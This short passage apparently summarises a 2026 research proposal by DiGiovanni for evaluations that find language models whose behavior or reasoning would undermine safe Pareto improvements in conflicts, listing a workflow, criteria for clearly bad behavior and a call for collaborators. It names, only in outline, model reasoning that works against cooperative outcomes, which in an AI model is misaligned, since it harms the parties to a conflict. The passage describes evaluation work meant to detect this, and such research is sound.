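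Researchers are also starting to test how models reason about conflict. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for finding models whose behavior or reasoning would interfere with safe Pareto improvements. It includes a workflow, next steps, rough criteria for clearly bad behavior and reasoning, and a call for collaborators to develop the tests.
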